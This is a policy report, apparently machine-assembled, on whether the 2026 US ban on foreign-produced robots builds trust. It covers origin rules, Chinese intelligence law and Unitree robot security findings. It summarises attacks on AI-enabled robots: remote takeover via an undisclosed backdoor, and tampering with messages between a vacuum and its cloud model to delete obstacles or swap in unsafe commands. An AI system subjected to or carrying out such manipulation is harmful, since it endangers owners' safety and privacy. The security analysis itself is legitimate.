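# Can Origin-Based Bans Establish Trust in Embodied AI Systems?

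## What it means to trust a robot, drone or other AI-enabled device

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that approves most electronic devices before they go on sale, barred new models of foreign-produced mobile robots from the American market. It added them to its Covered List, a register of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive the authorization it needs for import or sale. The agency had recently taken similar action on drones and consumer routers (FCC, 2026). The robot ban applies to every foreign country but evidently targets China, which has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoid robots, according to *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026).

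Under the ban, a robot's place of manufacture counts against it before anyone has inspected it. Whether such a rule gives a buyer good reason to trust the robots still on sale depends on what the buyer fears and on what it means to trust a machine.

### The parts of a warehouse robot

An embodied AI system is a physical machine, such as a robot, drone or self-driving vehicle, that senses its surroundings and acts on them under AI control. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), which reports a panel discussion at an engineering congress, stresses that the term covers the complete system and not just the AI model. One example is a wheeled robot that carries shelves around a warehouse. The FCC confirmed in August that automated warehouse vehicles may fall under the ban even if they only follow fixed paths, as the law firm Crowell explains in *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced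 Robotic Devices* (2026).

*AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026), a survey of connected robots, describes warehouse robots with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and readers for the tags on goods. The robots need these sensors to get down a cluttered aisle without hitting a forklift, but the same sensors can record the layout of the building, the stock on the shelves and anybody who walks past.

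A network link carries data off the machine and brings instructions back, and some robots have more than one. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a security assessment of three consumer robots, describes a lawnmower with a 4G modem that works independently of its Wi-Fi. A warehouse manager who put a firewall on the building's network would see none of the traffic on such a link.

The device also runs control software, which includes an operating system, motor drivers and a planner that picks the route. Part of this software is now often a learned model, a large set of numbers called "weights" that are adjusted in training so that the model can turn a camera image into an output such as "person ahead". Engineers can read ordinary code line by line to work out what it will do, but weights are much harder to read, so testers mostly have to run the model and watch what happens.

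Much of a device's work happens in a cloud service. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists shared maps, fleet scheduling and updates to the perception model among the jobs that suit the cloud, while collision avoidance has to run in hard real time. If the cloud service went down, a warehouse robot should still stop for a person, but it might not receive instructions about which shelf to fetch next.

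The last part is the update channel, the connection through which the maker changes the robot's software after sale. It matters because the buyer is trusting a product that can still change. A good maker uses the channel to fix security flaws, but anyone else who gains control of it can introduce new ones. Regulators can also block security updates by accident. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports that being on the Covered List blocks the procedure manufacturers use to send security fixes to robots the FCC has already approved. The FCC suspended that effect for robots within hours.

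*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an embodied system into four layers, from sensors and motors at the bottom to cloud services and updates at the top, and traces how problems in one layer spread to the others. False laser returns at the bottom can cause the planner to steer the device into an obstacle, and a corrupted update at the top can affect the motors.

### Four things a buyer may fear

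The agencies behind the robot ban gave two official reasons, a supply chain vulnerability and a cybersecurity risk. "Cybersecurity risk" covers at least three different events, and a buyer would guard against each differently.

The warehouse robot may collect data for someone other than its owner. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and monitored its network connections. The robot kept up persistent connections to outside servers and sent them detailed information about its own state without the user's explicit consent. The report's abstract also lists audio and visual data among what the robot sent, but its conclusions list only data on the robot's state. State data alone could still be useful to a competitor, since a month of position logs from a warehouse robot would give a fair picture of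 which goods move and when.

Someone may also take control of the robot remotely. The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the incidents that the agencies cite. One is a September 2025 exploit that let an attacker take over a Unitree robot and scan for others nearby, which raised the prospect of a takeover spreading from robot to robot. Another is an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs, which gave remote access to the cameras and full control of the machine. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research on robots that run on large AI models, describes an attack that doesn't require breaking into the robot itself. By altering messages between a robot vacuum and its cloud model, the attacker could delete an obstacle from what the model received or swap a safe command for an unsafe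 one.

A different worry is that the supplier, or the supplier's government, could cut off the buyer of a robot that works perfectly. Spare wheels or updates could stop arriving, or the cloud service could shut down. *Robotic vacuums may soon be banned. Here's why* (2026) quotes the FCC's stated concern that suppliers abroad might interrupt deliveries "at a time of their choosing".

A robot may also simply be badly made. FindLaw reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, stumbled on a way into the cameras and maps of about 7,000 other people's DJI Romo robot vacuums and reported the problem. DJI is a Chinese company best known for drones, but careless engineering is enough to explain the flaw, without DJI wanting strangers to see into its customers' homes. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a window-cleaning robot that received some of its updates over unencrypted HTTP. Unless the robot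 checks each file properly before installing it, anyone on the path between server and robot could replace the file.

Feng and colleagues describe the traditional engineering distinction between safety, which concerns random faults and accidents, and security, which concerns deliberate attacks. They add that the two often converge in a robot, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure. For trust, it matters more whose ill will the harm requires. Covert data collection by the maker requires ill will from the maker, while a takeover through a flaw requires an attacker's ill will and the maker's carelessness. Among the incidents that K&L Gates lists, Azdoufal's discovery and the Unitree exploit both show flaws that outsiders found. Only the robot dog backdoor points towards the maker's intentions, and the law firm qualifies that with "potentially". A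 planted backdoor can look identical in the code to a maintenance login that somebody forgot to remove.

Supporters of banning Chinese robots worry about deliberate harm. *Embodied AI*, a report from the Hudson Institute think tank, argues that a robot uprising is far less likely than a hostile regime using its lead in AI to steal technology from American companies, sabotage infrastructure and spy on Americans. A defect in a vacuum cleaner cannot prove or disprove this claim about a government, but it does show how little such a government would need to build for itself if the maker has left the device insecure.

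### Trust, trustworthiness and evidence

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as accepting that another person could do harm through ill will, or a lack of good will, while not expecting them to. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. In this sense, the warehouse manager merely relies on the robot's wheels. Trust goes to the robot's maker, the company that runs its cloud service, the suppliers of its chips and code, and any government that can give them orders, so asking whether to trust a robot mostly means asking whether to trust them.

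Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) argues that one party trusts another because it believes the other has an interest in taking its interests seriously, typically because the other wants the relationship to continue. A robot maker that hopes for repeat orders has such an interest, but this may count for little if the maker's government can compel it to hand over data. The best reason to consider origin is that a company's location helps show who can pressure it, whatever the state of its products today.

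This report distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and evidence of trustworthiness. Trust is the buyer's attitude. Trustworthiness belongs to the thing or the people trusted. A robot is trustworthy with respect to some harm if it and those who control it will not bring that harm about. Evidence of trustworthiness is whatever helps the buyer judge whether trust is deserved. In the lectures published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. People can err by trusting the untrustworthy or by refusing to trust those who deserve it.

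A ban can make buyers safer without giving them any evidence about the particular robot they buy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the market offers 50 foreign and 50 domestic models of warehouse robot, and that 10 of the foreign models and 3 of the domestic ones contain a hidden means of remote control. A manager who picks a model at random has a 13% chance of getting one of these. Banning the foreign models more than halves the risk, to 3 in 50, or 6%. But a manager who already owned a domestic robot faces the same 6% chance as before and has no better idea whether that robot is affected, because its origin was already on the label. Suppose a laboratory then examines the 50 domestic models and finds two of the three that are compromised. The chance for each remaining model drops to 1 in 48, about 2%, and the owners of the other two learn that their robots can be secretly controlled.

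An origin-based ban excludes a device because of where it was made, or who made or controls it, without examining how it behaves. Conduct-based assurance is evidence from audits, testing, certification or monitoring about what a device and its maker do. The Covered List contains two sorts of origin-based ban. Some entries name companies, such as Huawei and the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. The robot entry instead identifies equipment "by place of production, not by entity", according to the public notice from the FCC (2026). *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a recent shift from naming companies to listing whole categories of product.

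Conduct-based assurance does little to address the fear of a cut-off. A laboratory could take the warehouse robot apart, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether a foreign ministry will stop exports of its replacement parts next spring. That depends on the supplier's situation, which can change overnight without any change to the robot. Testing can help show how much a cut-off would hurt. A tester can disconnect the cloud service and see whether the robot still runs, or count the parts that only one factory makes. But estimating how likely a cut-off is requires a judgement about companies and governments, and origin is plainly relevant to that judgement.

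### What each side has to assume

The case for an origin-based ban, taken as a case about trust, rests on four premises:

1. A regulator can define origin and check it. The warehouse robot may combine a domestic frame and final assembly with foreign lidar and a model trained in a third country, and the rule needs an answer for it.
2. Origin predicts the harm that buyers fear. In the invented market above it did, because foreign models were bad more than three times as often. Whether real markets look like that is a matter of fact.
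3. The ban actually removes the excluded devices and their parts. The robot listing leaves earlier-approved models on sale and does not touch robots that people already own. Parts from an excluded maker may also sit inside products that carry another name.
4. What remains deserves trust.

The first three premises, if true, support the conclusion that the ban lowers risk. The fourth needs its own support, but supporters of bans tend to assume it. In a reaction to the robot listing published by the FCC, the trade group CPA said it hoped the listing would leave the making of essential equipment to "trusted manufacturers" who work under American security standards. The FCC's order keeps out one group of manufacturers, but it does not by itself show which security standards the others meet.

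A ban can have other justifications that don't need a fourth premise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots?* argues for acting early, before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign equipment became in telephone networks. It also welcomes the protected market that the ban creates for American manufacturers, which Beijing calls protectionism. But a policy can build an industry without giving the warehouse manager a reason to trust its robots.

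Testing also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the test can reveal the harm in question. Two weeks of recording the warehouse robot's traffic would probably expose a steady stream of data to an unknown server, but it would miss a function that stays dormant until a particular command arrives. The second is that the device has not changed since the test. Software updates make this doubtful from the first night, and a certificate covers only the version that was tested.

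Finally, the tester must be competent and independent. A buyer who relies on a certificate trusts the laboratory instead of the maker, and can ask, as Hardin would, whose interests the laboratory has reason to serve. The answer can be mixed even when the work is good. Mayoral-Vilches was independent of Unitree and found things that Unitree had not told its customers. But Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, a robot security company, and the report concludes that humanoids need the kind of AI security tool that the company develops. Another laboratory with a G1 could repeat the measurements, so this commercial interest is a reason to have them replicated rather than dismissed.

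## How the rules define where a device comes from

A regulator who bans foreign robots must decide whether a machine of mixed origin, such as the warehouse robot, counts as foreign. The US government has a definition for robots but uses other definitions for routers and cars, so a robot can count as domestic under facts that would make a router foreign.

### How a listing keeps a device off the market

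Congress provided for the Covered List in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The FCC keeps the list but cannot add to it on its own initiative. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's guide to the ban, the FCC has to wait for Congress, a national security agency or an expert interagency body to find that equipment poses an unacceptable risk. A body convened by the White House sent its finding on robots on 27 July 2026. The FCC concluded that the law required it to act and published the listing the next day, so it never had to decide for itself whether foreign robots are dangerous.

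Enforcement relies on the equipment authorization applications that makers already file. Every applicant must certify that the product is not covered equipment. Penalties for selling without authorization include fines, cease-and-desist orders and seizure, according to Morrison Foerster. This process does not require anyone to check whether the robot sends data abroad or contains a backdoor.

The finding attributes both the supply-chain and cybersecurity risks to the whole category, so a Swedish lawnmower and a Chinese humanoid get the same treatment. The maker of either can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval.

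### Which machines count as robots

The listing covers "advanced robotic devices", and a machine has to meet all four parts of the definition:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

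The warehouse robot meets all four criteria. The software can run on the machine or in the cloud, and the definition explicitly includes the weights of AI models, so a maker can't escape the ban by moving the robot's AI model to a data centre. The minimum connection speed excludes little, because any ordinary Wi-Fi link is faster.

The definition leaves out drones, underwater vehicles, rail vehicles, connected cars, many medical devices and fixed industrial arms. Some of these exclusions avoid overlap with other rules, but the one for fixed arms is harder to explain on security grounds. A fixed arm in a car factory may have cameras, a network link and cloud software, and a remote attacker who stopped it could stop the production line. It can't move around the building, which limits its use for spying, but the finding's supply chain argument applies to it just as well.

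Neither the robot listing nor the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule currently covers heavy foreign self-driving trucks. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the listing excludes connected vehicles of any weight, while the Commerce rule covers only those up to 10,000 pounds. Commerce has said it will deal with commercial vehicles separately.

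According to the FCC, the listing also does not affect sales to the government or use by federal agencies, so a military base could in principle buy a robot that a shop could not sell to a homeowner. Morgan Lewis notes that other procurement rules may still prevent the purchase. Congress is considering more specific limits. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reported in August that the House version of the annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, has a section directed at humanoid robots from "foreign adversary" countries. The FCC's robot listing, by contrast, treats Japan and China alike.

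### The domestic end product test

A robot is "foreign-produced" if it does not qualify as a "domestic end product". The government took the term "domestic end product" from the rules that implement the Buy American statute, which limits what federal agencies can purchase. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.101 General* requires that the article be manufactured in the United States and that its domestic components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029. Products made mostly of iron or steel have a separate test.

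Suppose a company assembles a robot in Ohio from $10,000 of components, of which $6,000 are American. The domestic share is 60%, so the robot counts as foreign-produced. To pass, the company would need more than $6,500 of American components now and more than $7,500 from 2029. A robot with $7,000 of American components passes today, but the same design would fail in 2029.

The $10,000 is the cost of the robot's components. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.003 Definitions* counts what the manufacturer pays for parts, including transport and import duty, and leaves out the cost of making the finished product. If the Ohio company spends $3,000 on assembly and testing, that money doesn't raise the domestic share. If it counted, the share would be $9,000 out of $13,000, or 69%, and the robot would pass. Even lawyers have blurred this distinction. Morrison Foerster describes the 65% as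 a share of the finished product's cost, while K&L Gates describes it as a share of the device's total value and puts the 2029 threshold at 70%. The regulation sets that threshold at 75%.

Because the test uses prices, a robot can switch between domestic and foreign even if its parts stay the same. If the foreign suppliers cut their prices by a fifth, the foreign parts in the Ohio robot would cost $3,200 instead of $4,000. The American share would rise to 65.2%, and the robot would count as domestic. A tariff can have the opposite effect. A robot with $6,600 of American parts and $3,400 of foreign ones passes at 66%, but a new 10% duty on the foreign parts would reduce the share to 63.8% and make the robot foreign.

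The bigger problem for security is that a part's cost is a poor guide to what it can do. A robot with $6,600 of American parts (frame, battery, wheels and motors) and $3,400 of foreign ones (lidar, cameras, radio and main computer) would count as domestic, although every part that senses, computes or communicates comes from abroad. A robot with $4,000 of American electronics and $6,000 of foreign mechanical parts would be banned. A separate FCC rule applies to chips from companies named on the Covered List, but most foreign chip makers are not on it.

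The test also applies only to direct components. The regulation defines a component as something "incorporated directly into an end product", regardless of where its own parts come from. On that wording, an American factory could solder foreign chips onto a control board and the whole cost of the board would count as domestic.

Cost makes more sense as a measure of supply risk, because a company that buys most of its parts at home has less to lose if foreign deliveries stop. But it is still a crude measure, since a $20 part with a single foreign supplier can halt production as surely as a $2,000 part while barely affecting the percentage.

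Parts from allied countries do not count towards the threshold for the robot listing either, so German lidar counts as foreign, just as Chinese lidar does. Sidley contrasts this with the Defense Department's own purchasing rules, which do count components from certain treaty partners.

### The exception for off-the-shelf goods

The procurement rules contain an exception that could greatly weaken the test. They waive the component threshold for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) products, which only have to be manufactured in the United States. If the exception applies to robots, a vacuum cleaner assembled in Ohio from $9,000 of foreign parts and $1,000 of American ones would count as domestic.

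Several readers of the rules think the waiver may apply to robots. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster both describe it as part of the standard that the robot listing adopted. The listing's definition refers to all of section 25.101(a), which contains the waiver. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* points out that the waiver would leave a mass-market consumer robot with only the requirement of US manufacture.

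The FCC's own restatements of the rule suggest otherwise. K&L Gates reports that the agency's FAQ describes a device as domestic "only if" its American components exceed 65%. The FCC's August notice revising its rule on power inverters cited the same section and listed the same two conditions, also without mentioning the waiver.

The COTS exception is also hard to use in practice, because procurement law reserves the COTS label for products that already sell in substantial quantities on the commercial market. The ban applies to new models, which nobody can lawfully sell in the United States without authorization. A new robot would therefore have to be an established commercial product before it could go on sale there. A maker might point to sales abroad or to a nearly identical older model, but it is unclear whether this would satisfy the FCC. A company that wants to rely on the exception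 should get an answer from the agency before building a factory.

The word "manufactured" is also ambiguous, because the definitions in this part of the procurement rules don't settle how much assembly counts as manufacture. Fitting the battery and wheels to an imported robot is presumably too little, and welding a frame and installing every part is presumably enough, but many factories will fall somewhere in between. If the COTS exception applies, the outcome depends entirely on how this word is interpreted.

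Anyone with the invoices could check the component share, but the FCC doesn't routinely receive them. The regulation treats parts of unknown origin as foreign, which gives makers a reason to keep records. According to Sidley, the burden has moved from consulting a government list to calculating costs and certifying the result. K&L Gates reports that in July the FCC proposed requiring makers to disclose lists of the hardware and software in their products. For now, whether a robot counts as domestic depends mostly on its maker's own calculation and certification.

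### Four meanings of origin

Origin can mean at least four things in US rules:

- **Place of production** is the robot listing's meaning, under which the maker's nationality is irrelevant.
- **Named producer** is how the Covered List treats Huawei and Kaspersky. These entries also reach the companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, wherever their factories are.
- **Ownership or legal jurisdiction** concerns who controls the company, and which government can give it orders.
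- **Origin of parts or software** looks inside the product, whatever the name on the outside.

The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule relies mainly on ownership and jurisdiction. It bars certain connectivity hardware and driving software when China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier. It also stops carmakers with such ties from selling connected cars with this technology in the United States, even if the cars are built there. The software bans begin with model year 2027 and the hardware bans with model year 2030, which gave carmakers time to find new suppliers, whereas the robot listing took effect immediately.

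Four cases show how far these meanings diverge.

| Robot | Place of production | Named producer | Ownership or jurisdiction | Parts or software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American design, built in Taiwan | Foreign | Allowed, unless its maker is listed | American | Depends on the parts |
| Built in Ohio by a Chinese-owned company, 70% American parts | Domestic | Allowed, unless the parent company is listed | Chinese | Mostly American parts, possibly Chinese software |
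| American brand after a Chinese takeover | Unchanged | Allowed, unless the new owner is listed | Chinese | Unchanged |
| European robot with a Chinese AI model | Foreign | Allowed, unless its maker is listed | European | Chinese model |

Under the robot listing, a robot built abroad is foreign even if its engineers and patents are American. A robot designed in the United States and built in Taiwan is therefore banned, even though no government hostile to the United States has any obvious control over it. The router listing is broader. Sidley explains that a router is foreign if any major stage of production, including design and development, took place abroad. A robot designed in Taipei and built in Texas from American parts would be domestic, while a router with the same history would be foreign.

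The Ohio factory should trouble supporters of the robot ban most, because the rule doesn't depend on who can put pressure on the maker. A Chinese parent company could write the Ohio robot's software, run its cloud service and control its update channel from Shenzhen, and the robot would still be outside the ban. The government collects details of ownership and software from companies that apply for a Conditional Approval, but a domestic end product needs no such approval, so its maker never has to provide these details.

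A takeover can also suddenly change a company's origin under a test based on ownership, even if its products and factories stay the same. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to hand ownership to Picea, its Chinese contract manufacturer. Under the robot listing, a Roomba from an Asian factory is foreign whoever owns the brand. For the owner of a Roomba with a camera, the change of ownership probably matters more than the factory's location, because the company that controls the brand may also control the updates.

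The European robot runs a Chinese "open-weight" model, meaning that the model's developer published the weights for anyone to download. The robot listing bans this robot because it comes from Europe, and would still ban it if the model were American. If the company moved production to Texas and bought enough American parts, the robot would count as domestic even with the Chinese weights still in it. That may be less alarming than it sounds, because a downloaded copy running on the robot does not depend on its developer and gives the developer no way to update it, although the training could have left unwanted behaviour in the weights.

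A rule based on the origin of software would at least apply to the model, but regulators would then have to classify it. The connected-vehicle rule exempts open-source software, which it defines by the availability of human-readable source code. Model weights are not readable in that sense, so an open-weight model does not fit the exemption well, even though anyone can obtain and modify it. A model's training data, base model and later adjustments might also come from three different countries.

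Place of production is harder to change and easier to check than the other meanings of origin. A company can change its name or restructure its ownership within weeks, but moving a factory takes years and is hard to hide. A regulator can visit the factory and ask for invoices, whereas tracing control through a chain of holding companies may require help from several foreign governments. The robot listing uses place of production, but this definition leaves out much of the information that makes origin interesting.

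### How some inverters stopped being foreign

On the day it listed robots, the FCC also listed foreign-produced power inverters, which convert current from solar panels or batteries into the kind the electricity grid uses. Both listings used the same definition of "foreign-produced", which lasted 23 days.

In a public notice dated 20 August, the FCC (2026) announced that inverters eligible for the section 45X tax credit no longer count as foreign-produced, even if they fail the 65% test. The credit rewards domestic production, so the affected inverters were presumably assembled in the United States from too many foreign parts. The Department of War reasoned that Congress and the president, by making these products eligible for the credit, had decided that they should count as domestic. It then determined that they did not pose the security risks identified in the original finding.

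That argument does not concern how an inverter behaves. If a remote attacker could shut down an inverter on 19 August, the attacker could still do it on 21 August. The department also removed inverters that cannot feed power to the grid, and the reason it gives in the same document is based on risk. It judged, correctly or not, that any failure in them has only local effects and does not threaten the wider power system.

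A more charitable reading of the tax credit change is that it still excludes makers that rely on certain foreign companies, because a qualifying inverter must not include material assistance from a "prohibited foreign entity". This test is closer to the ownership meaning of origin, and arguably to the fear behind the ban, than a percentage of component costs is. But on that reading, the government replaced one meaning of "foreign-produced" with another and kept the name, so a buyer who hears that an inverter is not foreign-produced now has to ask which of the two tests it passed.

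The change does not apply to robots, but it shows that "foreign-produced" is a legal status that a government department can revise in a few weeks. Morrison Foerster expects the robot listing to be refined similarly.

### Robots already on the market

For robots, the date of authorization matters as much as origin, since models authorized before the listing can stay on sale. Sidley warns companies to check each model separately, because a robot that was finished but still awaiting authorization on 28 July is banned, while an older, authorized model from the same production line can still be imported.

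Software updates for these older models depend on a waiver that the FCC issued within hours of the listing. Since December 2025, FCC rules have excluded listed equipment from "permissive changes", which let a maker modify an authorized product without seeking a new authorization. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted this exclusion until at least 1 January 2029 for robot software and firmware updates that prevent harm to consumers or keep devices working. The FCC had taken about a month to issue a similar waiver for foreign drones, which it listed the previous December.

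The robot waiver does not cover hardware. If the maker of the warehouse robot can no longer buy its lidar and wants to fit a different sensor, it will generally need separate permission. The same applies to replacing a suspect foreign radio with an American one, so the restriction can block a change that would make the robot safer.

EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the FCC gave Intel one year to keep using, maintaining and modifying the automated guided vehicles named in its petition. The vehicles carry materials around Intel's American chip factories. Intel had used them for more than 20 years, had found no proven domestic alternative that met its needs, and expected replacement to take years. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *Covered List Roundup* (2026), calls this the first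 waiver for hardware changes to a robot already on the market.

The FCC said it granted Intel the waiver to prevent "potential disruptions" to domestic chipmaking services, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). That is a sensible reason for a waiver, but it doesn't show that the vehicles are secure, and a foreign intelligence service would have strong reasons to want a robot in a chip factory. Intel also told the FCC that it was not sure whether the ban covered its vehicles and had requested the waiver as a precaution.

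## Whether country of origin predicts harmful behaviour

Labelling a robot foreign helps a buyer only if foreign robots cause the feared harms more often than others do. The best evidence would be a count, by country, of robots that their makers had secretly used against their owners. Nobody seems to have made such a count, and there may be few cases so far. A review that Mayoral-Vilches cites found no major public case of a cyberattack on a humanoid robot. Supporters of bans therefore base their argument mainly on what a government could force a company to do.

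### From a secret order to a software update

The argument is strongest for China, where the law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Article 14 lets the agencies demand this help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' work can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

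A robot maker could give an intelligence service unusually useful help. The maker of a warehouse robot could retrieve a map of a customer's building from its own cloud, or send an update that makes the robot stop on a certain day. Nobody would have to break in, because the robot already accepts its maker's software.

The maker would also have to keep its cooperation secret, because Article 7 requires both and Article 29 sets penalties for leaks. The customer would see what looked like an ordinary update.

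Good conduct so far is therefore weak evidence of good conduct later. A laboratory could correctly clear the warehouse robot a month before the order arrives. Michael Robbins, who runs the trade association AUVSI, told a House subcommittee in April that the risk is "not hypothetical; it is structural" even if a robot has no technical flaw (Robbins, 2026). AUVSI's members build robots and drones and compete with Chinese companies, which is a reason to check his argument, but it holds up fairly well.

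The concern that a government could give orders to whoever controls the software supports a narrower rule than the one the FCC adopted. The narrower rule would cover a Chinese-owned factory in Ohio but not an American design built in Taiwan. *China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a coerced manufacturer could insert a backdoor in the factory as well as through an update, so place of production also matters.

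The United States, like China, can compel its companies in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies order communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages without telling the foreigners. A German factory owner could object to an American robot on the same grounds. The two countries differ in how far a company can resist. In 2016 Apple publicly refused a court order to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. A Chinese company that publicly refused an order from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, would be taking a much bigger risk.

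### How far the two Chinese laws reach

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations the law creates "ill-defined and open-ended". CSIS goes further and argues that this and other Chinese security laws expose every Chinese-made component or program used abroad to several kinds of compromise. That claim is too strong if it means that the products are already unsafe, because a law can show that the state has the power to give an order but not how often it does so.

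The intelligence law also contains limits. Article 7 requires cooperation "in accordance with the law", Article 8 protects the legitimate rights and interests of organizations, and Article 27 lets them complain about agencies that exceed their powers. *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law*, from Stanford's DigiChina project, noted that the draft required "strict approval procedures" before security agencies could consult a company's data, and suggested that this might be a step towards narrowing the intelligence law.

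These limits are less reassuring because nobody outside the state can enforce them. The intelligence law does not require a court to approve a request in advance, and a company can complain only to the authorities. The law may also matter less than either side assumes. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes it as putting existing practice into writing, while adding some significant new principles. If Chinese agencies could already pressure companies before the law passed in 2017, repealing it would not remove the danger.

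This power also has drawbacks for the state. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the law led other countries to scrutinize Chinese companies and citizens in general. A robot maker that depends on exports has strong reasons not to get caught helping spies, and its government has reasons not to sacrifice an export industry for trivial secrets. But this restraint would be weakest in a war or a serious crisis, when a government might think the industry worth sacrificing.

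The second law, in force since September 2021, requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the Chinese government. Its official purpose is sensible. The rules aim to get flaws patched promptly and help users protect themselves, according to Mok (2021) in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that a company must send the details to a database at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology "within 2 days". These include the affected model and version and the technical characteristics of the flaw.

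The dispute is over what happens to reports of flaws after the ministry receives them. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry passes them to the national emergency response centre, which shares its own database with partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, concluded that the Ministry of State Security uses flaws reported to the government in its spying.

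The evidence that the 2021 rules increased such use is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso report that Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect and called the rules a "likely" cause. They concede that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. Even so, an intelligence agency that receives details of unpatched flaws would be unlikely to ignore them.

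According to Cary and Del Rosso, the rules stop researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the company and the ministry. Some accounts overstate this ban. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security*, for example, quotes the rules as forbidding anyone to "collect, sell or publish information on network product security vulnerabilities".

The reporting duty might give a Chinese agency access to a robot even if nobody planted a backdoor. If an outside researcher tells a Chinese maker about a flaw, the ministry should hear about it within two days, while the robot's owner may wait months for a patch. But this danger does not depend on where a robot is made either. The duty covers companies that do business in China, so an American company that sells robots in Shanghai would presumably have to report flaws in models it also makes in Texas. Cary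 and Del Rosso mention that regulators suspended their partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had failed to report a flaw in Log4j, an open-source program used around the world.

The United States also wants undisclosed flaws for its own hacking. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes a later Atlantic Council study that urged Washington to strengthen its supply of hacking tools. But American researchers report flaws to companies voluntarily, so the government doesn't automatically receive their reports.

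### What researchers found in Unitree robots

Outsiders have examined Unitree more closely than any other Chinese robot maker. Their findings fall well short of showing that the Chinese state has used the company's robots, but some are more worrying than others.

The most suspicious finding is a backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog, evidently the one that the agencies behind the ban cited. Two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found a remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. They tested the flaw on each other's robots and published it in March 2025. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group, Unitree's documentation did not mention the service, and anyone with the right key could use it, even to reach the network the robot was on. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that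 an outsider could also see where the robots were, and that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

Unitree told Axios that hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third-party service, that it had shut the service down, and that such services are a "common feature among many robots on the market". It said its newer models were unaffected. The researchers had raised their suspicions on Twitter in December 2023, but Unitree acted only after they published, cancelling the key within days. AHA! warns that the problem would return if Unitree issued another key, and advises owners to remove the service.

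It is unclear whether Unitree meant to spy on its customers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called the breach "intentional", but gave no evidence for this in the statement that Axios quotes. Makris said he could not tell whether it was a deliberate surveillance tool or "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Unitree must have chosen to install the service, so the remote access was deliberate, and the company failed to disclose it. But the service was a commercial product for reaching equipment behind firewalls, and the robots shipped with a standard password. A spy agency that wanted a private way in would probably have hidden it better. Whatever its purpose, the undisclosed access is a problem for buyers, who would be relying on Unitree not to misuse or lose the key.

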